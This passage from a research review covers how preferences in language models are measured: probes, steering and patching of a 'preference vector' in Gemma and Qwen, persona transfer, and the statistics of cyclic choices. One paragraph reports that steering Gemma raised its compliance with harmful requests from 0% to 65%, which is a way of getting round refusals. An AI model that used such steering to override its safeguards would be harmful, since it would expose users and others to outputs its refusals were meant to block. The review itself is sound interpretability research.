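In the example with two activations, a researcher can raise the mug's reading by adding the probe's weights to its activations. This gives activations of (1, 1.6) and a predicted utility of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, above the kayak's 0.2. The addition is certain to raise the reading, but whether the model now picks the mug depends on how later layers use this combination of activations, if they use it at all, to produce an answer. Steering tests this. It needs its own control, a random vector of the same length, because any large disturbance might change some answers.

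Activation patching replaces activations instead of adding to them. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, the donor, and saves the activations at a chosen layer and token. She then runs a second prompt, the recipient, and pastes the saved activations in at the matching place. If the recipient's answer changes to fit the donor, those activations carry something the model uses. The model produced the pasted activations itself, whereas steering can push it into states that never occur naturally. But patching transfers everything stored at that place, so it shows less than steering does about which quantity matters.

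The best direction for reading a quantity may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose that one activation equals an outcome's value plus the length of its description, and another equals the length alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the value, so the best direction for reading it is (1, −1). But when only the value rises by 1, the activations change by (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the activations raises the value but also lowers the encoded length, which may disturb the rest of the calculation.

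Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this mismatch when they studied truthfulness and sentiment in three open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions ranging from one that corrects for variation within each group, like (1, −1) in the example, to the plain difference between the groups' average activations, like (1, 0). They adjusted the strength of each push so that all the directions disturbed unrelated text equally. In all three models, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for reading was.

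Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a more extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the developer's instruction in only 13% of the conflicts they used for steering. When they steered with the direction that best separated the two outcomes, this rose to just 16%, and the model began to refuse and repeat itself. Steering at the same layer with the average of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, raised it to 53%. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a quantity, because even the direction that best separates the outcomes may be the wrong one to steer with.

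### Four requirements

Philosophers have faced the same problem with beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when something inside a model counts as a representation of truth. You can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a language model can't receive the winnings, and it isn't clear that it would care about them. Its activations, however, can be inspected in full. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal mark that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and that the model uses to compute its output.

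They set four standards for such a mark, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate about things the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence doesn't change the reading but negating the sentence reverses it. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading works for cities, numbers and people, and the model should use it.

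No single standard is enough to judge a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that detected true statements with more than 80% accuracy on data without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a coherent probe could be tracking "most Westerners believe this", which follows nearly the same logic as "this is true".

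Similar standards work for utility, with some changes. No independent record shows how much a kayak is worth to a model, so the only test of accuracy is the model's own choices. Negation is less helpful too, since the value of not receiving a kayak isn't simply the opposite of the value of receiving one. Lotteries could take its place. If a model follows expected utility theory, the reading for an even chance of a horse or a mug should be halfway between the readings for the two. A represented utility should therefore meet four requirements:

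1. It can be read out. A simple function of the activations predicts choices among items that the researcher did not use to train it.
2. It generalises. The same function works for new kinds of option and for new descriptions of old ones.
3. Changing it changes choices, in the expected direction and by more than a random vector does.
4. It is not merely a stand-in for another feature, such as topic, harm or public approval.

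A researcher can never fully meet the last requirement, because there is always another feature to consider. She can only rule out specific alternatives by finding cases where the predictions differ.

### A preference vector for tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested all four requirements to some extent. They studied Gemma-3-27B and a larger open-weight model, Qwen-3.5-122B. They looked for what they call an evaluative representation, a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, calling an ice cream good is an evaluation, whereas calling it cold is a description.

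They gave each model two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real requests from ChatGPT users, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. They used these choices to fit a utility to each task, then trained a ridge probe on 4,000 of the tasks. The probe used activations from the end of a user message that contained only one task, so it could not simply detect a choice between tasks that the model had already made.

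The probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities of new tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The researchers then divided the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 at a time and tested it on the one left out. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into numbers summarising its content. This probe did worse on both tests, and the gap was wider for new topics. The content of a task explains some of its utility, but the models' activations contain more information about it.

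Changing what the model prefers is a harder test of whether a probe is only picking up topics. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" and measured how the model's choices shifted. On tasks about the subject of the instruction, the change in the probe's reading correlated with the change in choices at about 0.95. In another test, they wrote a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence so that the person either loved or disliked a particular subject. The matching task had the largest shift of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons with Gemma and 26 of 28 with Qwen.

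All of these tests change the text of the prompt, so a description of the whole prompt might predict some of the shifts. But a probe that only classified the tasks would give the same reading before and after the change.

### Steering the choice

To test whether the probe's direction controls Gemma's choices, the team added this direction, which they call the preference vector, to the activations of one task's words and subtracted it from the other's. They did this at layer 23 on 150 pairs of tasks, in both orders, scaling the vector to at most 6% of the activations' average length. At the greatest strength, Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when they subtracted the vector from it and about 99% of the time when they added it. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Applying the preference vector to only one task changed the choice rate about half as much.

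The researchers used a smaller set of pairs, which partly overlapped with the main set, to select the layer, and they chose the 6% limit after seeing the main results. These decisions can inflate a small effect, but they are very unlikely to produce a swing from 1% to 99%. The swing is strong evidence that the vector can control Gemma's choices.

The steering result is weaker evidence that Gemma normally chooses by this direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from the activations of every token, 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering worked best. If the choices depended on this quantity alone, removing it would have turned every choice into a guess. Removing random directions left only 75% to 96% of choices the same. The researchers suggest that the model spreads the calculation over many directions, so it can still choose without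 this one. Other directions do carry similar information. After removing the original direction, they could train a new probe that predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics, though not on new ones.

The difference between adding and removing matters for claim 4. In the canteen, an announcement that the salad is excellent may persuade the man to take it. But if he chooses the same dishes on days without announcements, his choices don't normally depend on them. A better test would swap the two tasks' natural readings along the preference vector and change nothing else. If Gemma's choices then reversed, the natural differences in those readings would be causing those choices. If not, the large swings might come from pushing the activations beyond their usual range.

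Patching gives a rough idea of where the choice happens. The team ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and pasted activations from one run into the other at the end of the user's message. Pasting at all layers reversed the choice in 57% of 9,611 prompts. Pasting at one layer at a time had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had little effect at layer 35. Steering on the tasks' words worked best at layers 17 to 26. This order fits the idea that middle layers assess the two tasks and later layers act on a decision stored at the end of the message.

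The model seems to store its decision as the position of the chosen task. Suppose Gemma prefers a mathematics problem to another task in both orders, and the problem comes second in the donor prompt and first in the recipient. The recipient's answer will switch to the other task if the pasted activations carry "choose the second task", but will stay the same if they carry "choose the mathematics problem". A reversal in such a pair therefore shows that the activations carry the position of the chosen task, but it does not measure how much the model values that task.

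In a smaller test, 84% of choices reversed when the tasks were the same, but only 31% did when the recipient contained two unrelated tasks. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the activations also identify the preferred task, though they call the evidence tentative. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with reversals that lead away from that task.

Steering had little effect in Qwen. The probe read utilities slightly better than the one in Gemma, but at the best layer the strongest push moved choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Pushes up to 40 times as strong did not help much. The test used only ten pairs of tasks and one kind of steering. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, and Gilg and colleagues note that simple steering is known to work less well on such models. Given the results on conflicting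 instructions, Qwen may well use the information in some other form, but nobody has shown that it does.

### One vector for several personas

Gilg and colleagues tested whether different personas share one scale by applying the probe they had trained on Gemma's default assistant to six personas. These included a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. For each persona, they fitted new utilities to the choices Gemma made in that role and recorded new activations.

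The evil persona is the most informative because its preferences correlate slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). If the probe could only reproduce the assistant's ranking, its predictions should have roughly the same correlation with the evil persona's utilities, but the actual correlation was 0.24. Assuming roughly normal utilities, the probe put about 58% of pairs in the evil persona's order, whereas the assistant's ranking would get 45% right. The probe therefore reflects some of what the evil persona favours but misses most of it.

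The same pattern held for all 42 combinations of one persona's probe with another persona's choices. Each probe predicted the new persona's utilities better than the original persona's utilities did. But the probes also kept much of the ranking they had learned from the original persona. Among the personas other than the assistant, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the original persona's utilities and only 0.43 with the new persona's.

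Steering transferred much better. Across the six personas, the assistant's vector moved the share of choices for the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%. It could even make the evil persona choose helpful tasks. This counts against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely, because an evil persona that did so would choose the harmful task whichever task the researchers steered toward.

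The team also compared replies to 500 harmful requests with replies to harmless versions of the same requests. Gemma's reading was 4.52 points lower for the harmful replies under the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. The text encoder's prediction was lower for harmful replies in both cases, by 3.23 and 1.01 points, so a description of the conversation cannot account for the reversal in Gemma. The reversal occurred in only one of the four settings. In the other three, which used Qwen or took the reading at the end of the request, the gap narrowed without changing direction.

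Probes gave mixed results when a persona was trained into a model's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the ordinary model predicted the utilities of versions trained to be sarcastic, poetic or loving, among others, better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. But when the team trained Qwen to be a sadist, neither probe predicted the other model's utilities well. The assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. Either extensive retraining gives a model a new way of representing its preferences, or larger models keep their personas more separate from the start. Repeating the sadist experiment on Gemma would help decide between these explanations.

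An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, for the ICML machine-learning conference, described the representation as "largely shared across personas". The revised paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the correlations better.

### True and false statements

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although nobody trained it to. The researchers used 500 statements of each kind, about facts both models had learned. In some prompts the user asked the model to output the statement, and in others the statement appeared as the model's own answer. In Gemma, true statements had readings about 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones, so a random true statement would have a higher reading than a random false one about 91% of the time. The gap in Qwen was about 1.3 standard deviations.

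This could still be a preference about tasks. Developers train assistants to be honest, so an assistant should prefer being asked to say something true. When the prompt described Gemma as a compulsive liar, the gap reversed to −1.8. But the text encoder's prediction also reversed when the prompt included an instruction to lie, so Gemma's reversal here is weaker evidence than the one for harmful replies.

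The vector may reflect whether the current persona would endorse a reply, rather than how good an outcome would be for the world. The result is harder to explain on the second reading, because most everyday facts are neither good nor bad, and a falsehood can describe something wonderful. A 2025 study by Lu, Song and Wang also suggests the first reading. According to Gilg and colleagues, it found a single direction in a smaller Qwen model that controls judgments about values, sentiment and truth.

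A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by testing terrible truths, such as "Famines have killed millions of people", and pleasant falsehoods, such as "No one has ever died of hunger". A measure of how good the described world is would score the pleasant falsehoods higher, while a measure of what an honest assistant would endorse would score the terrible truths higher.

### A utility or a signal of what the persona favours

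If the network has a utility of its own beneath the roles, as one reading of these results suggests, probes trained on different personas should have something in common. The most likely candidate is the default assistant's ranking, since developers put so much effort into training the assistant. Gilg and colleagues looked for it in the part of each probe's predictions that neither the training persona nor the persona in the prompt could explain. This part resembled the mathematician's utilities slightly more than the assistant's, and it resembled those of two other personas almost as much. They found no sign of a fixed ranking beneath the roles.

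The other interpretation, that the vector is a general signal of what the current persona would favour, fits the evidence better. It explains why a single sentence of biography shifts the readings and why the same push works on both an evil character and a mathematician. When the researchers steered Gemma along the vector during ordinary conversation, the evil persona's replies became more evil but the default assistant's did not, which also fits this interpretation.

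On this second reading, the ranking belongs to the persona, and the network supplies a partly shared way of representing it. The ranking could still be just as much a preference. A mentalist, who requires a preference to be a real state that produces choices, could accept the signal as the persona's preference if it normally produces the persona's choices.

The vector might instead mark which task the model is about to work on, rather than how much it values that task. Pushing the vector would then only draw attention to the task. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out every explanation of this kind. One test would be to ask Gemma which of two tasks it would rather *skip*. Pushing a task up should make Gemma name it less often if the vector represents value, and more often if it only draws attention to the task.

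### Which claims now have support

For choices between tasks, claim 3 has good support in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. A simple function of the activations predicts the utilities of new tasks on new topics, and its predictions shift when the model's preferences change. The evidence for the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* is weaker, because the probes may have learned each outcome separately. Applying the preference vector to those outcomes would show whether Gemma uses the same scale for a fall in global poverty as for a mathematics problem.

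Claim 4 has partial support in Gemma and none so far in Qwen. The vector can control almost every choice Gemma makes, but Gemma makes nearly the same choices without it. Neither result applies directly to GPT-4o, the source of the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives, because outside researchers cannot record or change its activations.

A little evidence also bears on claim 5. Pushing Gemma along the vector raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and pushing it in the opposite direction made it refuse some harmless ones. The quantity can therefore influence behaviour when nobody is asking the model to compare two options. But claim 5 is about what the model does without such artificial pushes. A researcher could test this by recording the vector's reading during ordinary requests and checking whether it predicts which ones Gemma refuses, cuts short or does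 badly, after allowing for how harmful and how difficult they are.

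## Finding the cause of a cycle

The experiments on Gemma are meant to find what produces the orderly answers. People who call models unstable agents base their argument on the cycles among the remaining answers. A cycle has at least seven possible causes, and several of them have nothing to do with what the model values. A researcher should first rule out chance and faults in the questionnaire, because they are easy to check and can look like the other causes. She should conclude that a preference is cyclic only after ruling out the other explanations.

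### Sampling noise

Suppose a language model follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C. The odds multiply, so the odds for A over C are 81 to 1. The three probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.988. If a researcher asks each question once, the chance of getting A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.012, or about 1%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.988, also about 1%. So a model with a consistent scale still produces cycles in about 2.0% of such triads.

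The two directions are equally likely for every Bradley–Terry chooser, because the odds around the circle multiply to 1 (here 9 × 9 × 1/81). If one direction is clearly more common, that is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but a different model with a single ranking may still explain it.

To test for sampling noise, the researcher asks the same questions again in new conversations. If the model's true probability of choosing A over B is 90%, the chance that A fails to win a majority of 20 answers is less than 1 in 100,000. She should exclude the answers that revealed the cycle, because the most striking cycles in a survey of 500 outcomes are partly due to chance. With an open-weight model that answers without reasoning first, she can avoid sampling noise by reading the probabilities directly.

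### Position and label bias

Repeating a question doesn't remove a bias in how the survey presents it. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, the survey always lists the options alphabetically, and a bias adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the first option. The log-odds of A over B are then 0 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.2, and those of B over C are also 0.2, so the model picks A over B and B over C about 55% of the time each. The log-odds of A over C are −0.6, so the model picks C over A about 65% of the time. The majority answers form a cycle, and further repetition makes it look more certain. Averaging over both orders recovers the true ranking, which is C, B, A.

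Labels can also cause cycles. Suppose three options are equally good, but the model favors one letter in each pair by 1 in log-odds. If the options in each pair keep their letters throughout the survey, one option in each pair wins 73% of the time, and the winners form a cycle in about a quarter of such triads. Swapping the order doesn't help, because each letter moves with its option. The researcher has to draw new letters for every question.

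### Near-ties and options that resist comparison

If a model has a 55% chance of choosing A over B each time it is asked, B will still get more of 20 answers 25% of the time, and the two will tie 16% of the time. Collecting more answers will eventually reveal the small preference for A. But if the model has no preference among three options, the majority answers will form a cycle about a quarter of the time, no matter how many answers the researcher collects.

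Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, warn that experiments on people have the same weakness. A forced choice prevents people from saying that they are indifferent, and when their choices are close to 50–50, small samples can easily produce false majority cycles. They recommend letting people express indifference, and a prompt can give a language model the same option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* avoids much of the problem by scoring a triad only when the first two answers show strict preferences. If the options lie on a single scale, the third comparison should be the easiest, because it is between the outer two options and the gap between them is the sum of the other two gaps.

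A model may also be unable to compare two options, which is different from being indifferent between them. For example, it might always prefer a kayak with a paddle to the same kayak without one, but choose at random between either kayak and a course of piano lessons. It would then give the cyclic answers "kayak with paddle over kayak", "kayak over lessons" and "lessons over kayak with paddle" 25% of the time (1 × 0.5 × 0.5), and would never give the opposite cycle.

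Indifference would not produce this pattern. If the model considered the plain kayak and the lessons equally good, adding a paddle should make it choose the kayak. So the researcher can test a near-tie by slightly improving one option. If the choice stays at 50–50, the model has no settled way to compare the two, and its answers about them shouldn't count as evidence for or against a ranking.

### Factual confusion

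Cities have a fixed order by population, so a cycle of answers about which city is larger must contain at least one mistake. Mistaken beliefs can also cause cycles in preferences. For example, a model might always want to fund the charity that saves more lives, but change its estimate of how many lives a charity saves depending on which other charity it is compared with. The model's choices could then form a cycle even though its goal is the same in every answer.

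The researcher can test whether poor recall caused the cycle by stating the relevant facts in the prompt. If the cycle disappears once all three descriptions include the number of lives saved, poor recall was the likely cause. She can also ask the factual questions separately and check whether those answers form the same cycle.

### Three conditions on the percentages

After these checks, the researcher has a reliable percentage for each pair in the cycle. Three conditions help her to interpret them.

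Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Apart from exact ties, every triad meets this condition when the majority answers form a ranking.

Strong stochastic transitivity further requires that, in the same situation, P(A over C) be at least as large as both P(A over B) and P(B over C). Every Bradley–Terry chooser satisfies it, because the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C.

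The triangle condition tests for a mixture of orderings, in which each answer follows one of several rankings drawn at random. It states that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Any single ranking can match at most two of these three choices, because a ranking that matched all three would be a cycle. If the chooser switches between rankings, the average number of matches is therefore also at most two, however often it uses each one. The same limit applies to the cycle in the other direction.

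Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the condition with a student who meets his thesis adviser three times a week. She chooses the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She picks the place nearest to where she is teaching that day, but the student thinks her preferences run in a circle. Her three classrooms give the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and each step of the cycle agrees with two of the three rankings.

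Another student's adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices form a ranking, but no mixture of rankings can produce these percentages. To match the first two, at least 80% of the rankings would have to put A above B and B above C, so he would choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak condition | Strong condition | Sum around the circle |
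|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with odds of 9:1 and 9:1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Holds | Holds | 1.81 |
| One utility, with a very variable score for C | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.66 | Holds | Fails | 1.92 |
| First adviser | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fails | Fails | 2.00 |
| Second adviser | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Holds | Fails | 2.10 |
| Fixed cycle with occasional slips | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Fails | Fails | 2.70 |

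The second adviser may still have a ranking. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts a model in which the chooser draws a new ranking for every choice with one in which the chooser has fixed preferences during a block of questions and makes random errors. If the error rate can differ between pairs, a fixed ranking of A, B, C with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% gives exactly the second adviser's percentages. This explanation fails for the last row of the table, because under any fixed ranking the chooser would have to make an error on at least one pair 90% of the time.

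With five or fewer options, percentages that satisfy every triangle condition always fit some mixture of rankings. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, explains that this is no longer true with six. For eight options, a complete test needs at least 488 million inequalities. A researcher who suspects a particular cycle is therefore better off studying it alongside a few other options than testing a whole questionnaire.

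### Weights that shift with the pair

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to create situations in which people would make consistently intransitive choices. He designed the options using a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) defines this as a rule in which the chooser goes through several criteria in order and decides by the first one on which the options differ by more than a fixed threshold.

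Regenwetter and colleagues used an updated version of Tversky's gambles. Gamble *a* offers a 7/24 chance of $28.00. Each later gamble adds 1/24 to the chance and takes $1.40 off the prize, ending with gamble *e*, an 11/24 chance of $22.40. Suppose someone compares the chances first but ignores differences smaller than 4/24. She ignores the 1/24 difference between neighbouring gambles and takes the larger prize, so she picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *d* and *d* over *e*. But the chances of *a* and *e* differ by 4/24, so she picks *e* over *a*. Her choices form a cycle even though she follows the same rule every time.

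Cycles can also come from an additive difference rule, in which the chooser compares two options on each attribute, weighs the differences and adds them up. Take three flats, scored from 1 to 3:

| Flat | Size | Quiet | Low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the chooser adds the scores, each flat gets 6. Suppose instead that the chooser gives large differences extra weight, for example by squaring each difference. Flat A beats B by 1 on size and by 1 on price, for a total of 2, but B beats A by 2 on quiet, which counts as 4, so B wins. By the same calculation, C beats B and A beats C.

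A language model might do something similar if it gives the most weight to whichever difference stands out in the prompt. To test this, a researcher can reduce the difference that seems to decide one comparison and check whether that step of the cycle reverses. She needs to make the prediction before running the test, because it is easy to find some attribute that explains a cycle already observed. Telling the two rules apart is harder. *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) notes that both can explain intransitive choices and that nobody had compared them directly.

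### A mixture of orderings

The way a chooser combines rankings also matters. The flats rank ABC by size, BCA by quiet and CAB by low price. These are the rankings in the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Three voters with these rankings produce a two-to-one majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. Chawla and colleagues trace the idea back to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections, and credit Kenneth May with extending it to variable preferences in 1954.

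A single chooser could combine the three rankings in several ways:

| How the chooser uses size, quiet and price | A over B | Sum around the circle | Cycles when each question is asked once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws one attribute at random for each answer | 67% | 2.0 | 33% |
| Goes with the majority of attributes in each answer | 100% | 3.0 | 100% |
| Adds the scores and flips a coin if they are equal | 50% | 1.5 | 25% |

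A chooser has a mixture of orderings only if they draw one attribute for each answer. If they take a vote among the attributes each time, they have a fixed cycle, even though each attribute gives a consistent ranking of the flats. Chawla and colleagues describe language models as a "parliament of thoughts" whose decisions resemble voting, but their statistical model draws one ordering for each answer, which is more like letting a randomly chosen member of parliament decide. A language model that took a vote could break the triangle condition, which their mixture can never do.

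It is also unclear at what point a language model would randomly pick an ordering. A model that reasons before answering might settle on a principle early in its reasoning, such as protecting the young, and then follow it. If a model answers immediately, the only random step comes when the software samples the answer label, so the model can produce the same percentages as a mixture of orderings without ever adopting one.

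A researcher could sort a reasoning model's answers by the principle its written reasoning relies on. If each principle gives one ordering, the answers within each group should be transitive. The researcher could also ask the model to rank A, B and C many times. If the model has a mixture of the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB, it should give those three about equally often and the other three almost never. If it has one ranking with some noise, it should mostly give that ranking and similar ones.

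### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks with 50 options each. From each pair of options, the models chose the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma. The characters in the last task come from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment that put such dilemmas to people.

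To test for a single ordering, the team measured how far each model's percentages fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, averaged over triads. They compared this shortfall with the one in answers simulated from a single ordering with noise. The real shortfall was larger for nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained when they analysed each wording and presentation order separately, ranging from almost zero for Qwen 3.6 on cities to about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas. In one example, GPT-OSS sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

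They then fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley–Terry orderings, adding some random choices to each. They report an effective number of orderings, which takes their weights into account. For example, three orderings weighted 59%, 26% and 15% count as about 2.6, and three equally weighted ones count as 3. Asterisks mark fits in which the algorithm did not converge properly.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
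|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

A mixture has more adjustable numbers than a single ordering, so it will usually fit the same data better. Chawla and colleagues therefore left out all the answers to one fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture did as well as or better than both a standard Bradley–Terry model and one with added random choices. The largest gains were on the car dilemmas and half-lives. On jokes and cities the gains were small or absent. The paper attributes this to those fits having nearly one ordering, but its table shows several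 orderings for five of the seven models on jokes and for four on cities, so extra orderings don't always improve prediction.

### What the rejection of a single ordering covers

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true if the noise in every option's score comes from the same distribution. The probability of choosing the higher-scoring option then depends only on the gap between the two scores and never falls as the gap grows.

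It is not true if some scores vary more than others. Take a Thurstonian model with means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. The formula gives

P(A over B) = Φ(1/√0.02) ≈ 1.00
P(B over C) = Φ(1/√25.01) ≈ 0.58
P(A over C) = Φ(2/√25.01) ≈ 0.66.

Strong stochastic transitivity would require P(A over C) to be about 1.00. The model's probability is 34 percentage points lower, even though the model has only one utility. If asked each question once, it would also produce cycles in 20% of triads, nearly all in the same direction.

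Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model of this kind, so the test does not rule it out. But Chawla and colleagues cite it as the most direct example of the approach they reject, and they left it out of the comparison of predictions. Adding it would show whether a mixture still predicts better when the model it is compared with lets some options be vaguer than others.

Some of the disagreement arises because "random utility model" has two meanings. The 2010 companion paper uses a broad one, in which the scores can vary together in any way as long as they never tie. Such models produce exactly the same pairwise probabilities as mixtures of rankings, by a theorem the paper credits to Block and Marschak. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose is therefore a random utility model in this broad sense.

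Majority cycles would be better evidence against the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because its predicted majorities always follow the means. The GPT-OSS example looks like a majority cycle, but 50 options form 19,600 triads, so a single example needs confirmation with new answers. According to the appendix, the team also calculated violations of weak stochastic transitivity, but the results table covers only the strong condition and a test of whether the odds around each circle multiply to 1, as Bradley–Terry requires.

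The controls also leave some room for bias. Analysing each presentation order separately does not remove a constant position bias, which can create cycles within a single order. The main analysis handles this better because it combines equal numbers of questions in both orders. Bias from the option labels is harder to rule out. In the paper's pseudocode, the program draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them for all of that pair's questions. If the actual program did this, a bias towards certain letters would favour the same option every time. The team did not test for label effects separately. Such a bias could exaggerate the violations, but it would hardly help to predict pairs left out of the fit, since those pairs have their own random letters. The gains in prediction are therefore better evidence of real structure than the violations alone.

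### What the orderings might be

The number of orderings a model has doesn't closely follow how inconsistent it is. OLMo 3 has one ordering on half-lives, but its violation rate exceeds the rate expected from noise by 7.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 has about four orderings on the same task, and its excess is 2.1 points. Something other than a mixture of orderings must explain much of OLMo's inconsistency.

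Some of the orderings may come from differences between the prompts. The mixtures were fitted to answers combined from all four wordings, two of which gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. If the model ranks jokes differently as a comedian than as the default assistant, the fit could find two orderings even if each wording produces only one. Fitting a mixture to each wording separately would show how many orderings each one produces.

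Pairwise percentages also can't identify the orderings uniquely. An even mix of ABC and CBA gives 50% for every pair, but so does an even mix of BAC and CAB, or answering at random. Which of these the fit returns depends on its assumptions about how orderings and noise work. In simulated data that met these assumptions, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did less well with five, and the highest counts in the table are close to five.

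The factual tasks show that several orderings need not mean several sets of values. Models with conflicting moral views might well disagree with themselves about whom a car should hit, but nobody would attribute a conflict of values to a model that is inconsistent about the half-lives of isotopes. Chawla and colleagues call the factual cases "structured confusion". DeepSeek-R1 places Denver third among the 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the ordering with the greatest weight. In the paper's main text, 13.8% of triads that include Denver break strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% across the dataset. (An appendix puts the overall rate for DeepSeek at 42% without explaining the difference, so the comparison between Denver and other cities is more useful than either figure.)

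A simplified version of this case shows how hard it is to identify the cause. Suppose the model always ranks city X above city Y in size, but ranks Denver above both in 41% of answers and below both in the other 59%. It then picks X over Y 100% of the time, and each of them over Denver 59% of the time. These percentages violate strong stochastic transitivity, but the majority answers still rank the cities X, Y, Denver. A mixture of two orderings explains the percentages, but so does a single scale on which Denver's position is very uncertain. The percentages are also close to those in the Thurstonian example, where C corresponds to Denver.

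The moral case is easier to interpret for people than for models. In a mixture fitted to human answers about the car, the main ordering (59% weight) gave priority to children and pregnant women, and another (26%) gave priority to high-status people who were obeying the law. It makes sense that the answers contain different orderings, because they came from different people. Gemma 4 had a single ordering, which correlated at 0.68 with the main human one. Gemma 3 had about two, but neither matched the human orderings, so if they represent moral outlooks, the human data don't make them easy to recognise.

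The study still gives good evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, and against any single scale with the same noise for every option, for these seven language models. Its predictions also show that allowing several orderings captures something real about some tasks, but not what that is. Chawla and colleagues don't claim to explain the mechanism. They also acknowledge that they can't separate several orderings from noise that affects several options at once, and that nobody has independently validated the orderings. They suggest analysing the models' written reasoning or their activations.

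### A settled cyclic preference

A researcher has good reason to call a cyclic preference settled if the model repeats each step in new conversations, with the options in both orders, with new labels and in several wordings, even when the prompt states the facts and offers "equally good" as a reply. In a three-step cycle, the rates at which the model repeats each step should also add up to clearly more than 200%, the most that any mixture of rankings can produce. If each rate is 90%, the total is 270%.

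Twenty answers per pair are enough in that case, because the standard error of the sum is about 0.12. Steps of 70% are harder to judge because their sum is only 2.1, and the standard error with 20 answers per pair is about 0.18. Putting the sum three standard errors above 2 would take nearly 600 answers per pair. Few people would answer that many questions, but it is easy to collect that many answers from a language model. Chawla and colleagues did not apply the triangle condition to their models' answers, although their data would allow it. A triad whose sum reliably exceeded 2 would be evidence against both their mixture and a single ordering.

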